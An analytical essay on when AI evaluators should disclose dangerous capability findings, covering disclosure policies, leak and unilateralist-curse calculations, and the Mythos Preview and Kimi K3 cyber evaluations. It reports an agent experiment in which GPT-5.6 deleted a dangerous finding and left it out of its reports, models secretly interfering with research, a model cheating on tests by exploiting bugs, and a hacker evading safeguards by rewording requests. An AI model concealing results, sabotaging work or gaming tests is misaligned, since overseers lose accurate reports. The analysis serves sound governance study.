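When Transluce finds a behavioural flaw, such as flattery, deception or harmful advice about mental health, it decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing. It considers whether a fix is feasible, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public. There is less reason to wait if publishing would help people choose a safer product and do little to help anyone misuse the model.

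The deadline protects the public from a developer that would rather never disclose a problem. It also commits Transluce to a timetable before it knows what it will find, so one employee's optimism about a particular vulnerability matters less. But the requirement, as Transluce describes it, has each evaluator publish its own policy. If five evaluators had the same finding and deadlines from 30 to 90 days, the evaluator with the 30-day deadline would determine when the finding became public.

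The exceptions still lack a common rule. Transluce may withhold information if disclosing it "would foreseeably cause more harm than benefit", and it mentions open-weight models and other systems that nobody can patch. Applying this exception requires the same judgement that each evaluator makes in the model of the curse. If five evaluators apply it independently, the chance that at least one of them misjudges a finding with V* = −1 and publishes is again 58%.

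Another exception covers confidential agreements with developers, which may prevent Transluce from following its policy. Transluce promises to keep to the spirit of the policy as far as the agreement allows. It may give no advance warning to developers that retaliate against researchers or don't offer them legal protection.

### One finding, piece by piece

Evaluator A's prompts, which get an open-weight model to correct mistakes in a dangerous laboratory procedure, are an example of how these rules work together. The table divides the finding into parts and applies the two sets of government guidance to them. It assumes that A is a government institute and that the model is already public.

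| Part of the finding | Thurnherr's tier | ISED's audience |
|---|---|---|
| General standards for such a test | "No Brainers" | The public |
| How often the model gave correct help | "Gray Area" | The public, with a margin of error |
| The prompts | "High Trust" | The developer and trusted institutions |
| The corrected procedure | "High Trust" | Vetted recipients who need it |

Thurnherr puts detailed evaluation methods in the "Gray Area". But these prompts belong in the higher tier because the answer to the second question is yes, since a leak would clearly endanger national security. Thurnherr acknowledges that the categories are broad and that future work should divide them further. ISED doesn't separately discuss dangerous outputs like the corrected procedure, but its advice on test sets that contain instructions for making weapons would apply to them.

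ISED would allow A to send the prompts securely to institutes in the Network, while Thurnherr's questions would rule that out except perhaps for a close ally. ISED would also publish the success rate, whereas Thurnherr would consider case by case whether to share it even privately. Part of Thurnherr's caution doesn't apply here, since A tested a downloaded model without the developer's help and has no confidential access to lose.

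If the model were closed, Transluce's policy would probably treat A's prompts as a security vulnerability. A would report them to the developer, which could block them, and within about 60 days would publish a description of the weakness without details useful for making a weapon. Because the model is open, the developer can't fix the copies already downloaded, and the policy's exception for information hazards applies. A could still tell companies that host the model, which could filter requests on their servers. That would protect against misuse by people who rent access, but not by those who run the model themselves.

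Under the 2024 proposal, A would also report to the coordinator, who could alert the agencies responsible for biological defence. The agencies would need to know what kind of help the model gives and how reliably, but perhaps not the exact wording of the prompts.

Each of these schemes would prevent A's mistake of publishing the prompts. But they restrain only the evaluators who accept them. If A, B, C and D accepted a scheme but E did not, there would still be a 16% chance that E would publish a finding with V* = −1.

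### Each recipient can leak

A trusted circle needs enough organisations to be useful, but each one adds people who could reveal the finding and computers that someone could break into. If each recipient has an independent 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 10% with five recipients, 33% with twenty and 64% with fifty. The unilateralist's curse follows the same formula, with over-optimism in place of carelessness or theft. An agreement not to publish protects against recipients' misjudgements but not against theft.

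Attackers already target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents from earlier in the year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public AI models and ran up a substantial bill. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes that they obtained no sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security. Two failed or limited attacks on one organisation are too few to estimate how often leaks happen, but they show that an evaluator can make the kind of error that causes one.

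The objection is strongest against recipients who can't do much with what they receive. Suppose a leak of some prompts would do 50 units of harm. If each recipient has a 2% chance of leaking them, adding one raises the expected harm by at most 1 unit. Sharing with the developer of a closed model, which can block the prompts for all its customers, probably does far more good than that, but sharing with an institute that only wants to compare the prompts with its own may not.

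Sharing less detail can be as effective as sharing with fewer recipients. An agency preparing for more attacks may need only the success rate, so A can warn it without giving it anything worth stealing. The main advantage of sorting a finding into parts is that twenty organisations can be warned of a danger when only two are told how to produce it.

A leak also does less additional harm if others are likely to make the same discovery soon. With an open-weight model, A can't be sure that a misuser hasn't already found the prompts. Withholding the finding from defenders to prevent a leak then leaves them unprepared for misuse that may happen anyway.

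### When no patch ends the embargo

In software, the timing of the patch determines when to publish the details of a vulnerability. Before a patch exists, the details mainly help attackers. Once most users have installed it, the details do much less harm and help other programmers avoid the same error. With a dangerous AI capability, there may never be a point when publishing the details becomes much safer.

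AI capability findings differ in how easily they can be countered. The developer of a closed model may be able to block a jailbreak within weeks. If a model can find flaws in other programs, defenders can use it to find and repair them, although a new model may soon find more. A model's ability to help with pathogens is much harder to counter, because vaccines and detection systems can take years and no one can say in advance when they will be good enough. Transluce's deadline reflects this difference, since it applies only where a specific fix is feasible.

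Without a patch or a deadline, temporary secrecy can become permanent. That may be right for the prompts, but it would be wrong to hide permanently that the model gives such help. People need to know this to decide whether to release similar models, and it is of little use to someone who still has to find the prompts. The circle could therefore publish a general warning on a fixed date and decide later when, if ever, to release the method.

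The circle still needs a way to answer that question. The curse would return if any one of five members could end the secrecy, and requiring all five to agree would bring back the veto problem. A majority vote would wrongly release a finding with V* = −1 only 3% of the time. But with one vote a year and independent errors, the chance of at least one wrong release over ten years would be 27%. Members could reduce that risk by voting again only when the facts had changed, for example after regulators approved a vaccine or someone else published a similar method.

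## Whether evaluators behave like the agents in the model

A committee that votes every year on whether to release the same finding will probably repeat many of its earlier mistakes, because most of its members and evidence will be the same. The 27% chance of a wrong release over ten years, which assumes new errors at every vote, is therefore probably too high. Different evaluators can also repeat one another's mistakes. They may draw conclusions from one another's silence, want things other than the common good, or leave part of the decision to AI agents. The model leaves out all of these factors, which affect both the size of the curse and how well the remedies work.

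### Evaluators who make the same mistakes

An evaluator can overestimate the value of publishing a finding by misjudging what the AI model can do or what people would do with the finding. Other evaluators may well make the same mistake at the same time.

Evaluators often measure capabilities with the same tests. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 on the tasks that Lee and Brumley had published, so a fault in those tasks could have misled two governments as well as the academics who wrote them. A model that cheats can also mislead everyone who tests it. Forkast reports that METR caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had evaluated, for example by exploiting bugs in the test environment. METR concluded that none of its capability figures for the model were robust. Other evaluators' figures could be wrong for the same reason.

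Evaluators can also share bad habits. Tests by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and UK AISI all had unintended effects in the real world. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the common failure was a lack of monitoring.

Judgements about misuse depend on a threat model, an account of who might cause harm, how, and with what help. Evaluators whose staff trained together or moved between the same few organisations are likely to have similar threat models. If those models lead them all to underestimate what an unskilled person could do with a set of prompts, they will all overestimate the value of publication.

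To see how much this matters, one can split each evaluator's error, d, into a part S that all the evaluators share and a private part e:

d = √ρ × S + √(1 − ρ) × e

S and e each follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between errors, ρ, ranges from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The square roots keep the standard deviation of d at 1 whatever the value of ρ, so a single evaluator wrongly publishes a finding with V* = −1 about 16% of the time.

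With ρ = 0.5, the error is (S + e)/√2. An evaluator publishes if this is greater than 1, which happens when e is greater than √2 − S. For any given S, the private parts are independent, so the chance that all thirty evaluators stay silent is F(√2 − S)^30. If S is −1, so that everyone leans towards caution, at least one evaluator publishes 21% of the time. If S is 0, the figure is 91%. Averaging over all values of S, where f(S) describes how likely each value is, gives

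P = 1 − ∫ f(S) × F(√2 − S)^30 dS ≈ 0.71

The table gives the results for thirty evaluators and other correlations.

| Correlation | At least one wrongly publishes | A majority wrongly favours publication |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | over 99% | about 3 in a million |
| 0.5 | 71% | 8% |
| 0.8 | 46% | 13% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% |

If evaluators' errors have a correlation of 0.5, thirty evaluators are about as likely to publish a harmful finding as seven independent ones, so the curse is weaker but still serious. The 0.5 is only an illustration, since nobody seems to have measured how correlated real evaluators' errors are.

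Shared errors do more damage to voting. When S is above about 1.4, more than half of the evaluators will usually misjudge the finding and outvote the rest. This happens about 8% of the time, and adding voters barely helps, because they share the same S. Averaging the evaluators' estimates has the same limit, since only the private parts of the errors cancel. In a group of five, a correlation of 0.5 raises the chance of a wrong vote from 3% to 11%. Bostrom and colleagues recommend voting, but they expect it to reduce bias only if the members' biases are at least partly independent.

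Evaluators who are all too pessimistic can also withhold a good finding. When five evaluators can each publish a finding with V* = +1, all five keep it private about 1.5% of the time if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, compared with 0.01% if their errors are independent.

A group that wants better decisions should therefore look for members with different tests and threat models, since one more evaluator with the same training adds little to a vote. But an outsider who never joins the group, such as someone who downloads an open-weight model and tests it alone, may not share the established evaluators' caution. If five of the thirty evaluators are outsiders with independent errors and the other twenty-five have errors with a correlation of 0.5, the chance of a wrong publication rises from 71% to 87%.

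### What an evaluator can learn from the others' silence

In the basic model, each evaluator acts on its own impression. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* examines whether an evaluator that cared only about the common good and reasoned perfectly would do the same. The post adapts a 1998 analysis of jury verdicts by the game theorists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer. When a jury must be unanimous to convict, one juror can prevent a conviction, just as one evaluator can make a finding public.

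In the earlier example, fifteen evaluators each form a favourable or unfavourable impression of a finding, and each impression is right 75% of the time. Good and harmful findings are equally common, and publishing a harmful one is as bad as withholding a good one, so each evaluator wants the finding published if it is more likely to be good than harmful.

A set of strategies is an equilibrium if no evaluator could do better by changing only its own strategy. Suppose each evaluator publishes whenever its impression is favourable. As with A's prompts, the choice of an evaluator with a favourable impression matters only if the other fourteen stay silent, which would mean that they all have unfavourable impressions.

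The evaluator's own impression multiplies the odds that the finding is good by 3, while each of the other fourteen divides them by 3. The odds are therefore 3/3^14, or about 1 to 1.6 million. The evaluator should stay silent, so acting on first impressions is not an equilibrium.

Universal silence isn't an equilibrium either. Silence would give evaluators no information about the finding, so one with a favourable impression would still think it 75% likely to be good and should publish.

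There is an equilibrium between these extremes, in which an evaluator with an unfavourable impression stays silent and one with a favourable impression publishes with a probability x. If the finding is good, each of the others has a 75% chance of a favourable impression and so publishes with probability 0.75x. If it is harmful, each publishes with probability 0.25x. An evaluator will choose at random only if publishing and staying silent seem equally good, which requires

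0.75 × (1 − 0.75x)^14 = 0.25 × (1 − 0.25x)^14

The left side is the weight of the case in which the finding is good, this evaluator's impression is favourable and the other fourteen are silent. The right side is the weight of the same case for a harmful finding. Rearranging and taking the fourteenth root gives

(1 − 0.25x)/(1 − 0.75x) = 3^(1/14) ≈ 1.082

so x is about 0.145. An evaluator with an unfavourable impression would put the chance that the finding is good at only 10% if all the others were silent, so it has no reason to publish.

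Each evaluator then publishes a harmful finding about 3.6% of the time. The chance that at least one of the 15 publishes it is 1 − 0.9636^15, or 43%, compared with 99% if they all acted on first impressions. A good finding stays private 18% of the time.

Strategic reasoning also keeps the risk from approaching 100% as the group grows. With very many evaluators, each publishes so rarely that the chance of a harmful publication settles at about 42% and the chance of wrongly withholding a good finding at about 19%. If the evaluators' impressions were right 90% of the time, these limits would be 24% and 8%.

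Averaged over good and harmful findings, the fifteen evaluators are still wrong 30% of the time, compared with 25% for one evaluator deciding alone and less than 2% for a majority vote among the fifteen. Making the evaluators more cautious doesn't close the gap. If they consider a harmful publication twice as bad as a missed good one, harmful findings are published 19% of the time instead of 43%, but good ones stay private 52% of the time.

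Evaluators can do much better by talking to each other. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, a reply to this line of work, adds communication and mistrials to the jury models. Evaluators with the same aim and the same view of the stakes have no reason to lie in an informal poll, so they could share their impressions and follow the majority instead of guessing what others' silence means.

Silence is also harder to interpret for real evaluators. Another body may be silent because it never ran the test, because its contract forbids publication or because it is waiting for the developer to fix the problem. Suppose that each of the other fourteen has only a 10% chance of holding the finding and would publish on a favourable impression. Their silence then reduces the chance that the finding is good from 75% to 59%, so the evaluator should still publish. It breaks even when each of the others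 has a 14.5% chance of holding the finding. This percentage equals x because the arithmetic is the same whether an evaluator stays silent at random or because it has nothing to publish.

When every evaluator runs the same standard test on a new model, the others' silence about a result is good evidence that they decided against disclosing it. Silence is weak evidence of this when the result came from an unusual elicitation method, because the evaluator that found the method may be the only one to have tried it. In that case, the evaluator's main problem is error in its own estimate of the value of disclosure, and it needs a second opinion more than a correction for the size of the group.

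### Honest disagreement and other motives

Bostrom and colleagues assume that the value of an action doesn't depend on who takes it. This suggests that an evaluator can check its motives by asking whether it would be equally content for a competitor to publish the finding first. If it would not, it wants something besides the common good.

An evaluator with a striking result may want credit for being first, as well as press coverage, funding or customers. These rewards undermine the reasoning about silence described above, which assumes that an evaluator's choice makes no difference if somebody else publishes, because the choice makes a large difference to an evaluator that wants credit. The possibility that others will soon publish becomes a reason to hurry, when it should be a reason to wait and compare estimates.

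Commercial motives are hard to tell apart from honest disagreement, because both can lead to the same decision. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that UK AISI found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to be the most capable model in the world on individual cyber tasks, and about as good as Anthropic's Mythos, or slightly worse, at carrying out a whole attack. OpenAI offered a version of GPT-5.5 to the public, relying on safeguards to restrict its most dangerous uses, while Anthropic had not released Mythos. The companies may have disagreed honestly about whether safeguards would work, but OpenAI also stood to gain customers and Anthropic a reputation for caution. These decisions were about releasing models, but outsiders would have the same difficulty identifying the motives behind a decision to publish a finding.

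The reasons people give don't settle whether they are acting for the common good. As Bostrom and colleagues note, members of the UN Security Council often defend their vetoes by appealing to the common good, even though national interests presumably explain some of those vetoes. A government institute might similarly have reasons of both security and national rivalry to withhold a result.

The distinction matters because some remedies for honest error don't work when evaluators have other motives. Suppose one of five evaluators would gain from publishing a finding with V* = −1, and the gain matters as much to it as the harm does. It therefore adds 1 to its estimate before it decides, votes or shares the estimate with the others. The table shows the chance of publication under different rules, assuming independent errors.

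| Rule | All five want only the common good | One has a private motive but follows the rule | One has a private motive and ignores the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each acts alone | 58% | 75% | 75% |
| Each uses a bar of 1.13 | 8% | 19% | 53% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 7% | 51% |
| All average their estimates | 1% | 4% | 50% |

Voting and averaging can cope with one biased member in a group of five, because the other four dilute its influence. But neither works if a member ignores the result, and an evaluator with a private motive has a reason to ignore it. An evaluator that honestly overrates a finding can accept losing a vote, since the vote is more likely to be right than its own judgment. One that wants publicity may still want to disclose the finding even if it thinks the vote was right.

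Better evidence would not solve this problem either. If all five evaluators learned the exact value of a finding, the four with honest intentions would never publish a harmful one, but the fifth would still publish any finding whose harm it considered smaller than its own gain. Sharing evidence would help the others recognise its different motive, but they would still need a way to change its incentives. They could, for example, give public credit for confidential reports, so that a discoverer could wait without losing its claim to be first. A contract with a penalty could also work if the evaluator needed something from the other party.

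When anyone can publish, a desire for publicity is dangerous, but a desire for secrecy does little damage because others can still publish. A commercial interest in secrecy becomes the greater danger when one body can block publication.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) warns that an exception for information hazards could become a cover for self-interested secrecy, or "selective opacity". It proposes that a committee review each decision to restrict a result. The committee would include at least the lead researcher, a safety reviewer unconnected with the study and an outside expert in the subject. A company could replace the outside expert with its own safety team if the review required proprietary knowledge, but higher tiers of claim would still need a named external reviewer. The highest tier would need a formal body with standing members and written minutes,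 similar to the boards that review research on human subjects. The dangerous content would stay private.

This kind of review makes it harder for one person to withhold an embarrassing result by calling it dangerous. But the lead researcher still sits on the committee, and a company's own safety team may have an interest in the outcome. The committee also meets only when somebody proposes a restriction, so an evaluator that fails to notice a hazard, or wants the attention publication would bring, can publish without a review.

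### AI agents that find something dangerous

The basic formula treats each evaluator as one decider. An evaluator that uses AI agents to run experiments and write up the results may contain more than one, since an agent can leave a finding out of its report before any person has seen it.

In November 2026, Kezin, hronir and Chua tested how four models handle such findings (*GPT-5.6 won’t be Oppenheimer*). They told each model that it was an autonomous research agent and had made and verified a discovery no human could make in a lifetime. The model had to report its progress to an organisation and could send no other message. The prompt also said that these reports often leaked to the military.

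Each prompt contained one main finding and two or three additional ones, all from mathematics, biology or physics. Each field had eight main findings, five of which had both beneficial and harmful uses. The prompt never described a finding as dangerous or mentioned weapons or misuse, so the model had to recognise any danger on its own. One main finding was a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break much of today's encryption.

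OpenAI's GPT-5.6 left the dangerous finding out of 93% of its reports when told about the leaks. In 57% of the episodes it deleted the result and didn't report the finding. In one of these it destroyed its only copy of the factoring proof and sent a report that covered just routine results. But in another report it disclosed the factoring result and recommended treating it as a top priority.

The other three models, OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, rarely deleted the finding, and they always disclosed the deletion when they did. Disclosure matters to an evaluator because operators who know about a deletion can investigate and perhaps repeat the work. If the agent doesn't report it, they may believe that the experiment found nothing dangerous and tell the public so.

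The experiment doesn't test the unilateralist's curse directly. Each model believed that no human could find the result, so it had no reason to think about what other evaluators might do. It also had no private way to ask for advice, and the warning about leaks gave it a reason for secrecy that most evaluators' agents wouldn't have. The scenario was invented, and a model that suspected this might act differently in real work. The percentages therefore don't reliably indicate how often agents conceal findings in practice. They do show that a model can decide to withhold a finding without being told to, and that models differ widely.

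A rough calculation shows how the number of agents could matter. If five agents had access to the only copy of a result and each independently had a 57% chance of deleting it, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 99%, an extreme form of the veto problem. If thirty agents each had a separate copy and independently had a 7% chance of reporting the result, the chance that at least one would report it would be 89%. Agents running on the same model would probably share many errors, so both figures are likely to be too high. Even so, the same tendency to conceal could lead to permanent loss when agents share the only copy and to disclosure when each has its own.

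Evidence from agents doing less sensitive research is mixed. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reviewed the code and raw model outputs from two research projects and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. The agents began with more marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results. This is good evidence of honest reporting in those projects, but neither tested what an agent does with a discovery it considers dangerous. Anthropic, however, found transcripts in which models interfered with AI research they objected to, some secretly and others openly.

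An evaluator can guard against silent deletion by storing raw results where its agents can't alter them and comparing those results with the agents' reports. This returns the decision about disclosure to people, but it also creates a complete copy of every dangerous finding that someone could leak or steal.

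## How much harm or good a published finding does

Guarding every copy of a finding is worthwhile only if publishing it would do harm. Nobody can observe a finding's true value, V*, even after publication, because nobody sees what would have happened if the evaluator had stayed silent. But we can ask what defenders, attackers and rival developers learned from a publication, and how soon they would have learned it anyway. Two evaluations from 2026, of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, have enough of a public record to try this.

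### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reports the company's warning that the model had found thousands of software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. Under Project Glasswing, selected companies used the model to find and repair flaws in their own software. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) describes how Anthropic published summaries of the model's test scores but shared details of unpatched flaws only with people who could fix them.

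Britain's institute had tested the model before its release and published its own results within days. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was the first model to finish "The Last Ones", the simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It did not finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which represents an industrial control system.

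The institute gave average success rates, the number of attempts and the computing budget, and explained how its simulated networks are easier to attack than real ones. It advised organisations to install security updates, control access and keep logs. It published no prompts, transcripts or exploits with these results.

About three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed the same network attack in 2 of 10 attempts. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that defenders were losing their head start faster than expected. On expert tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models on the network attack, since a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%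 could plausibly produce three successes in ten.

The institute then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 (AISI, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). Anthropic's partners had been using this stronger version since April, so the first public scores had understated what the model could do.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks in June for its review *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The benchmarks mostly measure how well a model can exploit a known flaw. It found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

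Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding flaws. Across 21 organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on them. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw. Epoch AI still concluded that the model's abilities were more than hype and that wide access to them would probably force companies to fix flaws much faster.

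XBOW, a security company, also tested the model and found that it missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. XBOW added that giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results for less money.

### What readers could do with the Mythos results

The British scores gave defenders independent evidence that Anthropic's warning was serious. This mattered because OpenAI's Sam Altman had called the announcement "fear-based marketing". But a score doesn't identify a flaw to repair. Most repairs came from private access to the model, so they support controlled sharing more than publication.

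Attackers learned from the results that an AI model could carry out a whole attack on a weakly defended network. They couldn't use Mythos Preview, and the results contained nothing that would help them get more out of another model. Some were already succeeding with older models. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker with little apparent skill who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. Across more than 1,000 sessions, the two models flagged only ten breaches of their usage policies, and the hacker got around each flag by rewording the request.

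Rival developers learned how far ahead Anthropic was on a test that had also been run on other models, and that its model's performance was still improving at the largest computing budget tried. Shortly after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI expanded its programme that gives security specialists access to its models, but that programme had existed since February. Ding notes that public records can't show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. GPT-5.5 came so soon after the announcement that most of the work on it had probably already been done.

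Without the British publication, the public would have waited about a month for similar evidence. Few outsiders could test Mythos Preview, but Anthropic had already described its abilities, and academics published results for it in May. Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) reported in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the model achieved arbitrary code execution on 21 of ExploitBench's 41 flaws when they combined two versions of the test. They expected models this capable to be widely available within 6 to 12 months.

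### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI began offering Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release its weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes published their joint assessment on 23 July. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at cyber tasks, and an average of 76.2% for the leading US models. K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, whereas the leading US models achieved it on 20.

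K3 averaged 17 steps in "The Last Ones", well below the leading US models but about the same as Opus 4.6's result in April. According to CAISI's page, updated on 12 August, K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Four publicly released closed models had already completed it, the best in 7 of 10 attempts.

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or network attacks during the tests. The institutes called their results preliminary. Their estimate of K3's overall cyber ability had an unusually wide margin of error because it came from a single benchmark.

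People in Washington used these results to support opposite conclusions. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, cited K3's weaker scores in a post that played down the model. Three weeks later Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on a House committee on China, quoted the finding on safeguards in a letter to Lutnick and asked how the department would prevent cyber incidents. He also complained that CAISI had stopped publishing what it learned about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

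Other officials were more concerned with how Moonshot had built K3. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that the administration accused the company of training K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over such copying. The administration still supported open-weight models in general. Nothing in these statements suggests that the cyber results led to the threat of sanctions.

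Moonshot released the weights as planned, according to *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (Froman, 2026). Most defenders could do little with four days' notice, but they learned that a model capable of attacking small, poorly defended networks would soon be available to everyone, and that nobody could count on its safeguards.

An attacker could have learned that last fact by trying the model. It also mattered less once the weights were public, because people who run an open-weight model themselves can bypass its safeguards, however strong, as CAISI (2026) noted in its assessment of GLM-5.2. Attackers could learn from the comparison with GLM-5.2 which free model to choose, but they could have guessed this from K3's general performance.

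Moonshot probably learned little that it couldn't have measured itself, because ExploitBench is public. American developers gained a reliable estimate of the gap between K3 and their own models. Anyone with paid access could have run ExploitBench on K3, so those results would probably have come out within days or weeks. The network results might have taken much longer, because they came from the institutes' own simulation.

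In October, Moonshot announced that it had reduced the offensive cyber abilities of K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). If the assessment contributed to that decision, it did far more good than four days' warning. But fear of AI-assisted hacking was growing for many other reasons, and the timing alone doesn't show why Moonshot made the change.

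### Whether a finding would emerge anyway

Evaluators often have good reason to think a secret won't last. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July that the leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Secrecy about a closed model may therefore help for only a few months. Uren concludes that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is an "unwinnable battle" and that governments should concentrate on improving security.

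This is a strong argument for telling defenders early, but it doesn't justify publishing everything, because companies can use even a few months to repair their software. The case of the hacker with 14 victims shows that ordinary attacks no longer need the latest model, but it doesn't show that giving attackers an extra advantage would be harmless.

If a finding is likely to emerge anyway, that may not change whether publishing it is good or bad. Suppose that publishing a method would do 3 units of harm by helping attackers and 2 units of good by helping defenders, so its net value, V*, is −1. If there is an even chance that somebody else is about to publish the same method, both effects are halved and V* becomes −0.5, so publication still does more harm than good. The answer can change if attackers are likely to find the method privately and defenders aren't. If half the harm would happen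 without publication, publishing adds only 1.5 units of harm but still does 2 units of good, and V* becomes +0.5.

An evaluator therefore needs to ask who else would find the method, not just whether someone would. Its answer can be wrong like any other part of its estimate, and the evaluator that most overestimates the chance that attackers will rediscover the method is the most likely to publish. The argument that someone else would reveal the method anyway can also be circular. With five independent evaluators and a V* of −1, there is a 50% chance that at least one of the other four will publish. Each evaluator could use that risk to excuse publishing, although the risk exists only because all of them are free to publish.

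Others are also much less likely to rediscover an unusual elicitation method than a score on a standard test, so publishing the method makes much more difference.

### How news about capabilities affects a race

A score that is useless to an attacker can still do harm if it makes developers compete harder and neglect safety. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) modelled this mathematically in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. The Centre for the Governance of AI lists the paper as *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

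Two rivals, i and j, compete to deploy a powerful technology. Each begins with a capability, x, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a rival down, so its performance is k = x − s. The chance that i wins is

Pr(i wins) = e^(m × kᵢ) / [e^(m × kᵢ) + e^(m × kⱼ)]

The race's decisiveness, m, is how strongly performance determines the winner. When m is 0, the winner is random. With a performance lead of 0.1, the leader wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6, and 88% if m is 20.

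The winner deploys the technology. This succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that harms both rivals equally. Winning safely is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0. If the other side wins safely, the loser still gets 1 − η, where η measures how much it minds losing. Rival i therefore chooses its safety level to maximise

sᵢ × Pr(i wins) + (1 − η) × sⱼ × Pr(j wins)

Suppose both rivals know that they are equally capable. A small increase in i's safety raises its payoff in proportion to its chance of winning, which is 1/2. It also lowers that chance, at a rate of m/4, and each lost chance of winning costs it η × s. At the best level of safety these effects balance, so 1/2 = (m/4) × η × s, which gives

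s = 2/(mη)

or full safety if this exceeds 1. With η = 0.9, both rivals are completely safe when m is 2. At m = 6 they choose a safety level of 0.37, so the chance of disaster is 63%. At m = 20 it is 89%.

A wide capability gap makes the race safer. In an extremely decisive race, the leader's safety level is its lead in capability divided by η, up to 1. With η = 0.9, the chance of disaster is 90% if the lead is 0.09 and zero if the lead is 0.9 or more. The weaker rival gains nothing by cutting corners because it can't catch up.

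Revealing capabilities therefore reduces risk-taking in a race if the rivals are far apart and increases it if they are close. Before anyone knows how close they are, the net effect depends mainly on m. Emery-Xu and colleagues give an example in which η is 0.9 and each rival's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.44. Making capabilities public then lowers the overall risk if m is below about 6 and raises it if m is higher, compared with a race in which each side knows only its own capability. In a very uncertain race neither side takes risks, so the information makes no difference.

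Some history fits this pattern. The Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik in 1957 revealed a close rival, and the United States sped up its own satellite programme. In the same period, Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles, and the United States, thinking it was far behind, built its own as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Reliable public evidence of the Soviet stock would probably have slowed that race. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases don't test it.

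On this reasoning, the Kimi K3 assessment was more likely to calm competition than the comparison of GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview. K3 was far behind the leading US models on exploits, while GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were nearly level. But people can disagree about what counts as far behind. Chris McGuire, a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations, read the K3 assessment as putting China about six months behind in cyber capabilities. He told Froman that as long as China stays close, it will think it can catch up and will cut corners on safety to do so.

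The model simplifies AI competition in important ways. It has one prize and two rivals, and in its basic form only the winner can cause a disaster. In practice, companies that fall behind also release AI systems, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager find that races are more dangerous when the loser's carelessness can do harm too. They advise readers not to rely too heavily on any single model, including their own.

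Other research gives reasons both for and against disclosure. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a model by Fudenberg and Koh shows that hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace, which favours openness. An experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) linked riskier choices to a player's position in the race, which is a reason to worry about telling developers that they are losing. That result came from an exploratory analysis of a short, artificial game, so it is weak evidence about AI companies.

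### When a safety warning gives away progress

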